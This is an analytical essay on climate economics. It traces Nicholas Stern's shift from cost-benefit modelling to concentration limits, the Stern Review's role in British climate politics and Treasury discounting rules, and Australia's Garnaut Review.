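Stern set this out in January 2008 in the Ely lecture, an annual address to American economists. He preferred a limit on greenhouse gas concentrations over a limit on temperature, because governments cannot control temperature directly. The table shows the probabilities he used for eventual warming above the pre-industrial level, which came from the Hadley Centre's models.

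| Concentration (ppm CO2e) | Above 3°C | Above 4°C | Above 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 18% | 3% | 1% |
| 500 | 44% | 11% | 3% |
| 550 | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| 650 | 94% | 58% | 24% |
| 750 | 99% | 82% | 47% |

Business as usual would raise greenhouse gas concentrations to about 750 ppm or more by the end of the century. Stern argued that most people would want to keep the chance of 5°C of warming low, so he ruled out anything above 550 ppm and hoped for less than 500. He found it remarkable that Nordhaus and Mendelsohn still preferred 650 ppm or higher.

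The carbon price follows from the limit. To be on course for 550 ppm, the world would have to emit about 20 billion tonnes less in 2030 than under business as usual. The consultancy McKinsey had ranked measures for cutting emissions from cheapest to most expensive. If governments adopt them in that order until the cuts add up to 20 billion tonnes, the last one costs about €30 per tonne. A price of €30 should therefore be enough, and calculating it requires no estimate of climate damage. Britain later used the same principle to set carbon values consistent with its emissions targets.

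In *Why Economic Analysis Supports Strong Action on Climate Change*, Dietz and Stern (2008) gave a theoretical reason for fixing the quantity of emissions rather than their price. Nobody knows in advance exactly what emissions cuts will cost, so a government that fixes the price may get more or less pollution than it planned, while one that fixes the quantity may face a higher or lower bill. Weitzman had shown in 1974 that an unexpected bill does less harm than unplanned pollution when the damage from an extra tonne rises faster than the cost of removing one. Dietz and Stern thought this was true of the climate in the long run, since damage could rise steeply at dangerous temperatures while new technology kept the cost of cuts fairly flat. Their argument depends on the shape of the damage function, so it still requires some knowledge of damage, though much less than DICE does.

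The limit also gives a simple measure of the cost of waiting. Stern calculated that thirty more years without strong action would take concentrations to about 530 ppm. Holding them to 550 ppm from there might cost 3 or 4 per cent of GDP a year, compared with 1 per cent if action had started in 2008. He thought starting early was cheaper on most reasonable assumptions about discounting. With Weitzman's "trio of twos", which gives a discount rate of 6 per cent, the later costs have a present value 0.9 to 1.2 times that of the earlier ones if both last equally long. Even at that rate, there is little reason to wait if one accepts the limit, which defenders of the climate-policy ramp did not.

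### What the models leave out

Stern (2013), in *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change*, explained why he distrusted cost-benefit models. Most of them assume a rate of economic growth that doesn't depend on the climate. They subtract damage as a percentage of each year's output, with almost no effect on output the next year. In reality, a flood may destroy a port, and people may abandon a whole region or go to war over water. Losses like these also reduce what the economy can produce in later years.

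The damage functions are also mild. In the 2007 version of DICE, the share of output lost at T degrees of warming is approximately

1 − 1/(1 + 0.0028T²)

This gives an output loss of 6.5 per cent at 5°C, 22 per cent at 10°C and 50 per cent at 19°C. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year for a century, output would reach 7.2 times today's level. Losing half of it to 19°C of warming would still leave people 3.6 times as rich as now. Stern thought humanity might well be extinct at that temperature, or a much lower one.

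Stern made the same criticism of the Review's own modelling. In its worst case, the world warmed by more than 8°C by 2200 and lost 35 per cent of GDP, yet on the Review's growth assumptions people would still have been more than eight times as rich as in 2000.

Nordhaus told Stern that there was not enough evidence to extrapolate reliably above 3°C, and that damage figures for high temperatures were "placeholders" that modellers should vary to see how much they affect the results. This is a fair defence of DICE as a research tool, since nobody meant it to describe 19°C of warming. But cutting emissions is beneficial partly because it avoids high temperatures, so anyone who uses the model to choose a policy is relying on the placeholders.

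Stern attributed the low estimates to researchers' methods. Some researchers compare places with different climates, such as Helsinki and Madrid, which reveals little about the effects of storms, floods or a failed monsoon. Others count only the loss of farm output. Agriculture makes up about 15 per cent of India's GDP, so a 20 per cent fall in yields appears as a loss of only 3 per cent of GDP, even if hundreds of millions of people depend on those crops.

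GDP is also a poor measure of mass death. China's recorded GDP fell by 4 to 5 per cent a year during the Great Leap Forward and the famine of 1958 to 1962, when 20 to 30 million or more people died. Some models put a money value on each life, but Stern thought it more honest to report deaths separately than to hide them in a total.

Stern agreed with much of what Weitzman had written about insuring against catastrophe, but thought that talk of tail risks made the danger sound remote. He put the chance of eventually passing 4°C at 20 to 60 per cent on the emissions path of the time. That part of his case has weakened, because in 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, and 4°C this century now looks much more like a tail risk. His criticism of the models' structure does not depend on how likely 4°C is.

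The assumption about how warming affects growth may matter most. If warming cut the growth rate from 2 to 1 per cent for a century, output would end up 63 per cent lower than without warming, a larger loss than DICE gives for 19°C. But people would still be 2.7 times as rich as today, so descendants end up poorer only if growth stops or reverses. Economists still disagree widely about the size of the effect.

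In 2014 Dietz and Stern changed DICE so that warming could harm economic growth, losses rose more steeply, and the climate could be more sensitive. According to The Independent, they found that living standards could begin to fall later this century without strong emissions cuts. The recommended carbon price for 2015 rose to between $32 and $103 per tonne of carbon dioxide, even though they did not lower Nordhaus's δ. The result supports Stern's claim that DICE's recommendations depend on these assumptions, but he and Dietz based the new assumptions largely on their own judgement.

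### How much did Stern change his mind?

In the technical annex to their 2006 postscript, Stern's team already wrote that formal models "should not be the first claim on our attention". Dietz and Stern repeated this in 2008, calling it "misleading and dangerous" to base policy on minimising the present value of costs in a model. They complained that too many analysts had ignored the Review's warnings against taking its modelling literally. Barker (2008), in *The economics of avoiding dangerous climate change*, likewise read the Review as part of a move from cost-benefit analysis to risk analysis.

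In the Ely lecture, Stern said he was not using a different theory. He wanted to go back to the principles from which economists had derived the standard methods of cost-benefit analysis. Economists developed those methods for small changes, such as a new road, that leave the rest of the economy largely unchanged, whereas climate policy involves a choice between very different futures for the whole world. He still gave models a "valuable supplementary role". For example, he wanted to check a carbon price derived from the limit against the social cost of carbon, and to revise the policy if the two were far apart.

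So Stern had preferred a direct comparison of dangers and costs from the beginning. Critics may still have been justified in concentrating on the model, because the press notice for the launch gave great prominence to its estimated losses of 5 to 20 per cent.

By 2013 Stern had come to think it "irresponsible" to treat the leading cost-benefit models as a sensible central case, though he still hoped for a better generation of them. Carbon Tax Center's *Sir Nicholas Stern* (2016) reproduces a later comment in which he said a body of research had "systematically and grossly underestimated" the risks. He added that it had missed how quickly new technologies become cheaper as companies produce more of them.

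From 2021 Stern developed the argument with Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics. Their working paper that year argued that integrated assessment models overstate the cost of action and understate its benefits. The models usually assume that the economy is already efficient, so every cut in emissions means giving something up. Real economies have too little investment in research, too little lending to risky projects, and badly planned cities and power grids. A policy that corrects some of these failures while cutting emissions may cost much less. Stern and Stiglitz wanted to derive the carbon price from an agreed temperature limit, as a commission they led had done in 2017, when it recommended $50 to $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide by 2030.

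In *The Growth Story of the 21st Century* (2025), Stern went further and presented the shift to clean energy as a source of growth. The Cambridge Literary Festival's announcement of a talk on the book, also titled *The Growth Story of the 21st Century* (2026), describes a case for a transformation that brings both prosperity and a healthier planet. This is a substantial change from 2006, when he compared the cost of action to an insurance premium. If action pays for itself, governments can justify it without a damage estimate or much fear of catastrophe. Cheap solar power and batteries support this argument for part of the economy, but it is harder to believe for steel, aviation or farming.

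### What a limit leaves undecided

Stern in effect followed Nordhaus's 2006 advice to openly impose a limit on warming instead of lowering the discount rate. But someone still has to choose the limit, and that involves weighing costs against benefits.

By Stern's own figures, moving from 750 to 550 ppm lowers the chance of passing 5°C by 40 percentage points, for about 1 per cent of GDP a year. Going from 550 to 450 ppm lowers it by another 6 points, for a further 2 or 3 per cent. Each point of risk removed costs at least 13 times as much in the second move. Stern thought the first move was clearly worth making and was much more cautious about the second. That is a cost-benefit judgement, even if he never put a price on the damage, and he said that the cost should help to guide the target.

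The approach therefore depends on emissions cuts being fairly cheap. Dietz and Stern tried to show that the cuts could not plausibly cost as much as 10 per cent of GDP, the top of a range given by the energy economist John Weyant. They said this would require an average cost of $1,000 per tonne of carbon dioxide, far more than most clean technologies cost, but their own figures give about $280. They seem to have confused tonnes of carbon with tonnes of carbon dioxide, a mistake they accuse Mendelsohn of making in the same article. A cost of 10 per cent is still unlikely, and still smaller than the worst losses they feared, but the margin is narrower than they claimed.

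Stern often calls the risks "immense", but a government cannot work out from that word how much to spend. A rough comparison is enough when a large reduction in risk costs 1 per cent of GDP, but not for choosing between warming limits of 1.5 and 2°C, or between climate policy and protection against pandemics. In 2021 Joseph Aldy and three other economists defended the social cost of carbon on similar grounds. A government can use a price derived from a target to meet that target, but not to judge whether the target is worth meeting.

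Stern and Stiglitz replied to this kind of objection by arguing that a damage estimate from an unreliable model does not settle the matter either. In their view, such an estimate depends on the same judgements, hidden in assumptions that few people can inspect, whereas almost every government had considered the scientific evidence and agreed to the limits in the Paris Agreement. They also thought that the danger rises so steeply above those limits that a precise calculation would add little. Their criticism of models is persuasive when applied to those meant to find the single best policy. However, the Paris limits were also a political compromise, so governments' agreement to them is weak evidence that the benefits of limiting warming to 1.5°C exceed the costs.

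A limit does not remove the ethical dispute about future generations either. Dietz and Stern warned in 2008 that treating climate policy purely as risk management "may blur the ethical trade-offs", because one generation pays for protection that later generations receive. Someone who cares little about people in 2200 will choose a looser limit, just as they would choose a higher δ.

Temperature limits are also hard to apply once the world has missed them. Stern now accepts that warming will pass 1.5°C. A model that finds the cheapest way to stay below 1.5°C then has no solution, and governments must decide how much to spend to avoid each further tenth of a degree. That decision requires at least a rough estimate of the damage each tenth would cause.

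### Stern's reassessment in 2026

Stern had been saying for years that the Review was too optimistic. MIT Technology Review's *Nicholas Stern* (2011) reported that he thought he had underestimated the investment needed. CCCEP's *Stern Review 15th anniversary* (2021) answered Tol and Yohe's charge of alarmism with slides stating that the Review had underestimated the risks, the damage at a given temperature and the probability of high temperatures.

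On 30 October 2026, twenty years after the Review was published, Stern wrote in the magazine *Prospect* that the main change since then was in the science of tipping points, such as the collapse of the Amazon forest or of ice sheets. He said evidence now suggested that 2 to 2.5°C of warming could trigger them, not the 3.5 or 4°C his team had assumed. The Review's model was even further off, with 5°C as its most likely threshold for a catastrophe. In 2008, Dietz and Stern had already cited research suggesting that as little as 1°C might be enough.

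Stern also thought carbon pricing and regulation were crucial but not enough. Governments had to support research, help capital markets manage risk, and steer the development of cities, transport and power grids. In a *Guardian* article reprinted in Covering Climate Now's *Money Won't Matter on a Dead Planet* (2026), Fiona Harvey reported that he would now put more emphasis on nature, because biodiversity loss is a serious economic threat in itself.

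Harvey herself concluded that Stern had underestimated the speed of warming and its economic consequences, and overestimated the cost of renewable energy. She is right about renewable energy, but the point about speed is doubtful because the Review's forecast of 2 to 3°C by 2050 now looks, if anything, slightly high. The claim in the 2021 slides about the probability of high temperatures is also doubtful. The IPCC's latest range for climate sensitivity has a slightly lower upper end than the one Stern used in the Ely lecture, and emissions are well below the path the Review's model assumed. The case that the Review was too mild rests mainly on the harm a given amount of warming would do.

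Stern also remembered the original target as stricter than it was. He wrote that in 2006 his team had spoken of cutting global emissions by 80 per cent between 1990 and 2050. Even the Review's path to 450 ppm required a smaller global cut, and 80 per cent was at the top of the range it proposed for rich countries. The move to net zero by 2050 therefore tightened the target more than he suggested.

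Stern still defended the Review's conclusions. He wrote in *Prospect* that it had "stood the test of time", and on 27 November he said in *The lessons of my 2006 landmark climate review matter more than ever* (Stern, 2026) that its case for action was even stronger now. But he no longer wanted to express the worst dangers as a percentage of GDP, which he said "seems spurious" for events that could displace billions of people and reverse economic growth.

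## Why a Treasury review changed climate politics in Britain

The Review's GDP percentages, which Stern now distrusts, were politically useful in 2006 because they let ministers, companies and campaigners argue for emissions cuts in the terms the Treasury used for everything else. Ministers had promised the law that became the Climate Change Act of 2008 a few weeks before the Review came out, so the Review probably played a smaller role in it than many people in British politics think.

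### The politics of 2005 and 2006

Some of the first people to ask the Treasury for more work on climate change were sceptics. On 6 July 2005 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, whose members included Nigel Lawson, published a report on the economics of climate change. The committee questioned the IPCC's objectivity and wanted the Treasury to do much more to work out the costs and benefits of climate policy and explain them to the public. Brown announced the Stern Review thirteen days later. If the report prompted him, Lawson helped bring about a study he later attacked. But Brown had another reason to act. Blair had made climate change a main theme of Britain's presidency of the G8, a group of large economies, and hosted its leaders at Gleneagles in Scotland the same week the committee's report came out.

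*Explaining Radical Policy Change* is the fullest account of what followed. It was written by Neil Carter, a political scientist at the University of York, and Michael Jacobs, who advised Brown on climate and energy from 2004 to 2010. Carter and Jacobs credit the climate law mainly to the campaign group Friends of the Earth, which in May 2005 began demanding a law to make the government cut emissions every year. By the end of September 2006, 412 of the 646 MPs had signed a motion in favour.

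David Cameron, Conservative leader since December 2005, was using the environment to change his party's image. He endorsed the campaign's proposed law on 1 September 2006. Within six weeks David Miliband, the environment secretary, announced that the government would introduce one. "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea," Miliband said privately. Carter and Jacobs call the result a "competitive consensus", in which each of the three main parties tried to look greener than the others.

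This competition had already changed the Treasury's position once. In June 2006 the government had to set a cap for the second phase of the European Union's emissions trading scheme, which requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne they emit. Departments disagreed about how far below business as usual to set the cap, within a range of 4.1 to 8 million tonnes of carbon, and the Treasury wanted the lower end. Cameron publicly called for the upper end. Miliband then persuaded Brown to accept the full 8 million tonnes, four months before the Review appeared.

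Ministers also encouraged people to put pressure on them. Blair's office invited a group of business leaders to write him an open letter demanding tougher targets. In December 2005 Brown asked the heads of environmental groups to organise a mass campaign like Make Poverty History, so that the government could justify stronger policies. The Review probably served a similar purpose, so it is hard to treat it as an independent cause of what the government did next.

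### What the Treasury's name added

Until 2006 the environment department was formally responsible for climate policy, but the Treasury and the trade department had most of the power. Both thought that emissions trading would achieve most of the emissions cuts and that the government should otherwise intervene as little as possible. Outside experts had trouble persuading the Treasury. A witness later told a House of Commons committee that Treasury officials tend to suspect anyone with a strong case for a policy of being after public money, and that they take "some degree of pride at saying no".

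Officials could hardly treat Stern that way. He was the government's most senior economist, and their own minister had asked him for the work. They also already favoured his main recommendation, a price on carbon. The witness added that the Treasury follows the direction set by its ministers, in this case the Chancellor.

According to Carter and Jacobs, the Review turned climate change from an environmental issue into an economic one. Press coverage rose sharply after publication. Business groups began to talk about a "low carbon economy", often quoting Stern, and in 2007 the Confederation of British Industry called for stronger targets. A senior civil servant told Carter and Jacobs that the Review was "really very important in building the economic case". Gillard (2016) also calls Stern's economic argument pivotal but cites Carter and Jacobs, so this is not separate evidence. The public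 statements by business groups are better evidence than the interviews, because Jacobs had worked for the minister who commissioned the Review and most of the interviewees had helped to make the policies they were describing. However, the letter to Blair shows that some companies had changed sides before the Review.

Politicians also changed the argument as they used it. The Stern Review mentioned new markets for clean technology but argued mainly that emissions cuts were worth their cost. Ministers and opposition leaders preferred to talk about jobs and growth, particularly after the 2008 financial crash. In July 2009 the government published an industrial strategy with £405 million for green industries, a policy that would be hard to derive from the Review's loss estimates.

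The Treasury itself changed less than the people who quoted its report. In the week of publication, a commentator for Progressive Britain (2006) was surprised to see all three party leaders competing to promote green taxes. Five weeks later, Brown doubled the tax on most short flights and raised fuel duty roughly in line with inflation. Tim Yeo, the Conservative chairman of the Commons Environmental Audit Committee, called Brown's statement "grossly inadequate", according to the Birmingham Post. In February 2008 the Commons Treasury Committee published a report on what the Review implied for Treasury policy. The committee accepted the Review's estimate of the cost of action, but the fact that it still had to ask the question fifteen months after publication suggests that the Treasury had been slow to change.

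Treasury officials later opposed the European Union's renewable energy target in 2007 and had misgivings about the first carbon budgets in 2009. In 2019 the Chancellor, Philip Hammond, warned that reaching net zero would cost more than £1 trillion. The Review seems to have helped mainly by giving other departments, businesses and campaigners an argument with the Treasury's authority behind it, which they could use when the Treasury resisted climate policies.

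### Did the Review lead to the Climate Change Act?

The Act became law in November 2008. It sets an emissions target for 2050 and requires the government to set five-year limits, called carbon budgets, about twelve years ahead. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the budgets and reports on progress. The government may reject the committee's advice but must explain why.

The Commons witness said that the Review led to all of this, but Miliband had announced the law by mid-October 2006, before the Review came out on the 30th. Ministers probably knew what Stern would conclude, which may have helped Miliband with sceptical colleagues. Yet Carter and Jacobs report that all their interviewees thought Cameron's change of position was critical. It removed the risk that the opposition would attack the government for going too far.

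The main parts of the Act also came from other sources. Friends of the Earth had proposed binding targets. The economists Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash had suggested in 2003 that an independent body should oversee carbon policy, much as the Bank of England sets interest rates. Miliband set up the Office of Climate Change in September 2006, again before the Review was published, and its staff drafted the bill.

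MPs do not seem to have based their votes on a cost-benefit comparison either. The government's own assessment of the bill put the cost at up to £205 billion and the benefits at no more than £110 billion. Peter Lilley, a former Conservative minister, pointed this out in Parliament and voted against the bill, which the Commons passed by 463 votes to 3. A few months later, when the Act was already law, the government published a new assessment with costs of up to about £400 billion and benefits of up to about £1 trillion.

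The Review had even less to do with raising the 2050 target from a 60 per cent cut in emissions to 80 per cent. The original figure came from the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution's advice in 2000, and the government kept it in the draft bill. The new Committee, already working under Adair Turner before the Act passed, recommended 80 per cent in October 2008.

1. The world should keep expected warming close to 2°C and make 4°C very unlikely.
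2. To do this, it has to cut its emissions roughly in half by 2050, to between 20 and 24 billion tonnes a year.
3. Shared equally among about 9 billion people, that allows a little over 2 tonnes per person.
4. British emissions would have to fall by about 80 per cent from their 1990 level to meet this limit.

This argument contains no damage estimate or discount rate. It resembles the risk-management approach of Stern's Ely lecture that January. The Review had proposed cuts of 60 to 80 per cent for rich countries, so a minister could have cited it for either target. The Committee checked that the cost was bearable, and its cost estimate was close to Stern's.

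Political scientists put more weight on the general surge of concern. Jordan and Lorenzoni (2007), in *Is there now a political climate for policy change?*, placed the Review within a revival of the British environmental movement and asked whether it was a turning point or "just another missed opportunity". Lockwood (2013), in *The Political Sustainability of the 2008 Climate Change Act*, attributed the Act's adoption to an issue-attention cycle, in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem and loses interest as the costs become clear. Even at the height of the cycle, only 5 to 10 per cent of people named the environment as one of the main issues facing the country.

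Without the Review, Britain would very probably still have passed a climate law by 2008 or 2009. All three main parties supported one, and nearly two-thirds of MPs had signed a motion calling for it. The Committee on Climate Change would probably still have recommended an 80 per cent cut in emissions by 2050, because it based that target on climate science and equal emissions per person. The European Union would also have pushed policy in the same direction. The targets its leaders agreed in March 2007 required Britain to get 15 per cent of its energy from renewable sources by 2020, up from about 2 per cent.

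The Review may have had more effect on what came after the vote than on the vote itself. The government's March 2006 plan contained new measures to cut emissions by 2 to 3 million tonnes a year, while its July 2009 plan aimed for more than 9 million. Carter and Jacobs were surprised that this active period lasted over four years, since such surges usually end within a year. They think the economic argument helped to prolong it through the recession.

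New institutions probably mattered more than the Review itself. Two years after it was published, the business secretary was still ready to approve a large coal-fired power station at Kingsnorth in Kent. The government's position changed only after October 2008, when Prime Minister Gordon Brown moved energy policy into a new climate ministry under Ed Miliband. In April 2009 Miliband ruled out new coal plants unless they captured at least part of their carbon.

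### A carbon value from damage, then from the target

The government adopted the Review's damage estimate in official rules but used it for less than two years. When a department compares options for a road or a power station, it needs a value for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a project would add or save. In December 2007 the environment department told officials to use a "shadow price" of about £25 per tonne for emissions in that year, rising by 2 per cent a year. The department based this price on the Review's estimate that a tonne would do $30 of damage if the world was on course for 550 ppm, adjusted for inflation and the years that had passed.

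The choice of emissions path greatly affected the shadow price. The Review's business-as-usual figure of $85 per tonne would have given a price of about £72. By using $30, officials assumed that the rest of the world would take Stern's advice. The new value barely differed from the old one. Since 2002 departments had used £70 per tonne of carbon for emissions in 2000, rising by £1 a year, which also comes to about £25 per tonne of carbon dioxide for 2007 in the same units and prices.

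The shadow price soon conflicted with the Climate Change Act. If meeting the Act's carbon budgets required measures that cost £70 per tonne, a department that valued a tonne at £40 would reject those measures. In July 2009 the new climate ministry therefore replaced the shadow price with target-consistent values, based on the cost of the cuts needed to meet the targets. The government revised them in 2021, after Parliament had adopted net zero. The table gives the central values in pounds per tonne of carbon dioxide, each in prices from around the time it was set.

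| Year of emissions | Shadow price (2007) | Target-consistent (2009) | Target-consistent (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 33 | 60 | 241 |
| 2030 | 40 | 70 | 280 |
| 2050 | 60 | 200 | 378 |

The 2009 figure for 2020 applied only to emissions outside the emissions trading scheme, such as those from home heating and road transport. Inside the scheme the value was £25, in line with the expected permit price, and the two values were to merge by 2030.

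A project that saves a tonne in 2030 for £50 fails under the shadow price but passes under the 2009 values. One that costs £200 passes only under the 2021 values. Inflation explains a small part of the increase. Most of the rest comes from a stricter target, which requires more expensive cuts, and officials could justify the higher values without changing any estimate of climate damage. The British government therefore kept the risk-management approach to carbon valuation but dropped the Review's model.

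### The Review in the Treasury's discounting rules

The Review's best-documented effect was on the Treasury's discounting rules. In July 2008 the Treasury added a supplement on transfers between generations to the Green Book, its manual for appraising public projects. The February 2026 version, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), still cited the Review's ethical objection to pure time preference as the reason for the rule.

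The Treasury's headline discount rate was then 3.5 per cent, made up of 0.5 per cent for pure time preference (δ), 1 per cent for catastrophic risk, and 2 per cent because people were likely to get richer. The rate fell to 3 per cent after 30 years and 2.5 per cent after 75. For projects with effects beyond 50 years, officials had to repeat the calculation without the 0.5 per cent and explain the difference.

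Suppose a project costs £6 million now and will produce a benefit worth £100 million in a hundred years. At the standard rates the benefit has a present value of £5.1 million, so the project fails. Without pure time preference the benefit has a present value of £7.7 million, so the project passes. Officials had to report both results, but ministers had no rule for choosing between them.

The test was much milder than the Review's own discounting because the Treasury assumed faster growth and kept its 1 per cent allowance for catastrophic risk. That allowance is ten times the Review's allowance for extinction, although it also covers lesser disruptions and some ordinary project risk. The next table shows what a pound due in a hundred years is worth today under different rules, including two proposed in 2026.

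| Rule | Value today |
|---|---|
| Standard Green Book rates before October 2026 | 5p |
| The same, without pure time preference | 8p |
| The Review's 1.4 per cent | 25p |
| Standard rates proposed in June 2026 | 8p |
| Rates proposed for "social insurance" projects in June 2026 | 34p |

The last two come from *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study that HM Treasury commissioned after complaints that the discount rate was unfair to large schemes whose benefits arrive late. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom recommended a headline rate of 3 per cent. They kept δ at 0.5 per cent, raised η from 1 to 1.25, and lowered expected growth from 2 to 1.5 per cent. They also subtracted 0.5 percentage points for the chance of rare economic disasters, because that chance makes a guaranteed future benefit more valuable.

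0.5 + (1.25 × 1.5) − 0.5 = 1.875 per cent

They rounded this up to 2 per cent, partly because inflation-linked government bonds were paying about that much, and added 1 per cent for the risk of a typical project.

Freeman and Groom also recommended dropping the test without pure time preference, which would remove the Review's ethical rule from the manual. They thought the Treasury should give one answer that reflects its best view of social welfare. They also thought officials should show the undiscounted benefits over time so that ministers can discuss fairness between generations separately. For effects beyond 125 years, however, they wanted officials to analyse welfare directly instead of applying a standard discount rate. Dietz and colleagues had argued in 2007 for starting the analysis that way.

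Freeman and Groom made a proposal that is closer to Weitzman's argument than to Stern's. They recommended a discount rate of only 1.5 per cent, falling to 0.75 per cent after 75 years, for projects that protect society against severe disasters and bring the most benefit when it is in crisis, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. A pound a century away would then be worth more than it was in the Review, without any change in δ. Emissions cuts would qualify less clearly, since much of their benefit comes from preventing ordinary damage in a world that is still growing richer.

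HM Treasury revised the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026, two days before the Review's twentieth anniversary. According to the University of York (2026), the Treasury cut the headline rate to 3 per cent and promised to review it every five years. Ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part. If the accepted recommendations included dropping the test, the Treasury has abandoned, after 18 years, the only idea it explicitly took from the Review's ethics. Under Freeman and Groom's schedule, though, the standard rates alone would give a distant benefit about as much weight as the test did.

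### The Act without a consensus

The Climate Change Act lasted longer than its early critics hoped, but the agreement between the parties has broken down. Signs of the breakdown appeared soon after the Act passed. *The politics of climate change in the UK* (Carter, 2014) describes how criticism from the right weakened Cameron's commitment once he was Prime Minister. By March 2013 the *Daily Telegraph* was calling for repeal. Lockwood replied in *Is the Climate Change Act safe?* (2013) that he had never thought a law could guarantee a low-carbon future, because "politics always trumps law".

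Support among Conservatives had always been weaker than the vote suggested. In a survey of Conservative MPs in July 2008, a third were not convinced that people were changing the climate. In January 2010, 141 of the party's parliamentary candidates ranked cutting Britain's carbon footprint last out of 19 priorities. These figures suggest the Review had not persuaded the party. Most of its MPs were probably following their leader, and could change position when the leader did.

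Parliament still raised the 2050 target from 80 per cent to net zero in 2019, under the Conservative Prime Minister Theresa May. The consensus began to weaken under Rishi Sunak, who delayed several climate policies in 2023. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. Reform UK, a populist party to the right of the Conservatives, had already said it would scrap the net zero target. In *The political sustainability of climate policy revisited* (University of Sussex, 2025), Lockwood noted that the two parties together had 48 per cent in the polls and called them an existential threat to the Act.

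Lockwood thought the Act had depended on the consensus for its protection, and that many people had wrongly assumed it would keep that consensus in place. A policy lasts if it creates groups who would lose from its repeal. The Act has created some, such as workers and firms in offshore wind, but many of the new jobs are less unionised than those in oil and gas and have worse conditions. Households are still paying for the subsidies of the 2000s and 2010s. They also get little benefit from cheap wind and solar power, because gas plants often set the price of electricity. Lockwood thought the Act's defenders needed to lower bills soon and win over the trade unions.

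The Stern Review compared the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from climate change for the whole world, but Britain produced only about 2 per cent of global emissions in 2006 and produces less than 1 per cent now. British households pay for British cuts, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries and later generations. The comparison therefore supports a national law only if that law helps persuade other governments to act. Many countries passed similar laws, though Lockwood thought the resemblance was sometimes superficial.

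Labour is still in government, so the Conservatives cannot carry out their pledge before the next general election, which is due by August 2029. A new government could then repeal the Act with an ordinary majority in Parliament.

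## The Garnaut Review and Australia's carbon price

In July 2014 Australia's Parliament repealed the country's main climate law, a carbon price that had been in force for two years. Britain's Parliament could likewise repeal its main climate law after the next election. Like Britain, Australia had commissioned an economic review before it legislated. Ross Garnaut, the economist who led it, knew the objections to the Stern Review and changed the method to meet some of them.

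### A cost-benefit test for one country

Garnaut had been economic adviser to Prime Minister Bob Hawke and later ambassador to China. Garnaut (2008) recalled that in April 2007 Kevin Rudd, then leader of the Labor opposition, asked him to study the effects of climate change on Australia and the policies that might deal with it. The leaders of the eight states and territories, all governed by Labor, joined in the request. According to the Australian journalist Peter Martin (2008), nobody paid much attention at first. But Rudd won the federal election in November 2007, and the national government joined the project. Garnaut delivered his final report on 30 September 2008.

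Garnaut asked how much mitigation would be best for Australians, which is harder to answer than Stern's question of whether the world would gain from cutting emissions. Australia produced only about 1.5 per cent of global emissions, so its own cuts would hardly affect its climate. Garnaut therefore compared scenarios in which all the major countries acted together and Australia did its share. He calculated that share by dividing a limited global emissions budget among countries, with allowances that moved gradually towards the same amount per person. Australia's allowance would shrink, while those of fast-growing developing countries could rise at first.

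Garnaut described his framework again in a 2010 lecture that Crikey (2010) published. It divides the damage that mitigation could prevent into four types.

1. Market losses that economists can estimate from existing evidence, such as lower farm output.
2. Market losses for which the evidence is too thin, so that modellers have to rely on judgement.
3. The risk that the outcome will be much worse than the middle estimate. People pay to avoid such risks, so reducing them has an insurance value.
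4. Losses of things without a market price, such as health, long life and the Great Barrier Reef.

Garnaut quantified only the first two types, and only up to 2100. He left the insurance value and the non-market losses to judgement, whereas Stern's team had modelled both risk and non-market damage in PAGE2002. Garnaut later wondered whether crude estimates would have given the insurance value more influence on policy.

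### Two discount rates and three futures

Garnaut set δ at 0.05 per cent, even lower than Stern's 0.1 per cent, and used two values of η. With growth of 1.3 per cent a year, an η of 1 gives a discount rate of about 1.4 per cent and an η of 2 gives about 2.7 per cent. He applied these rates only when comparing the welfare of different generations. For investment that mitigation would displace, he used the return the investment would have earned, according to slides by Garnaut (2015). This partly meets Nordhaus's objection that money spent on emissions cuts could have been invested more productively.

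Garnaut's main results appear below. The cost figures come from *Nordhaus, Stern, and Garnaut* (Howes, Jotzo and Wyrwoll, 2011). They are present values as a share of Australia's national income over the century, after subtracting the market damage avoided. Howes and Jotzo had worked on Garnaut's review.

| | No mitigation | 550 ppm | 450 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net cost at the 1.4% rate | 0 | 3.2% | about 3.9% |
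| Net cost at the 2.7% rate | 0 | 3.3% | about 4.2% |
| Chance of starting large-scale melting in Greenland | close to certain in time | 26% | 10% |
| Australia's emissions cut by 2050, from 2000 levels | none | 80% | 90% |

Garnaut ranked 450 ppm as the best policy and doing nothing as the worst. The modelled figures alone give the opposite ranking, but he also considered what the model left out. Without mitigation, he expected more than 5°C of warming this century. The losses he could measure would exceed 7 per cent of national income by 2100, and he thought the effects on civilisation would probably be catastrophic. He thought avoiding that was worth a net cost of just over 3 per cent.

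The choice between 550 and 450 ppm was closer. The stricter target cost another 0.7 to 0.9 per cent of income and lowered the chance of large-scale melting in Greenland by 16 percentage points. If that were the only benefit, the target would justify its extra cost only if the melting would do Australians harm worth more than about 5 per cent of the century's income. Garnaut also counted lower risks of other disasters and a better chance of saving the reef. He thought these benefits were together worth almost 1 per cent of income, but he gave no calculation to support this.

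*Consequences that would haunt humanity until the end of time* (Martin, 2008) reprinted the report's last chapter. In it Garnaut argued, as Stern's team had, that governments can stop cutting emissions but cannot undo the effects of inaction. If scientists discovered by 2020 that the danger was much smaller than they had thought, Australia would have paid about 2 per cent of its income for insurance it did not need. Howes and colleagues found the comparison with insurance slightly misleading, because people usually insure against unlikely events and Garnaut thought inaction would probably lead to catastrophe.

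The discount rate also seems to matter little in the table, largely because the model stops in 2100. According to Climate Change Australia's *Weighing the costs and benefits of climate change action*, Garnaut said in his 2011 update that reasonable changes in the rate did not affect the case for action. That is true of the modelled costs, but the rate greatly affects how much weight later losses receive. If climate change takes a constant percentage of income for ever, the simplified method used above for the Review's losses places about 96 per cent of the total weight after 2100 at Garnaut's lower rate, 29 per cent at his higher rate, and about 8 per cent with the values Nordhaus used in 2008 (δ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2). The dispute about discounting therefore bears mainly on Garnaut's judgement, made outside the model, about what the distant benefits were worth.

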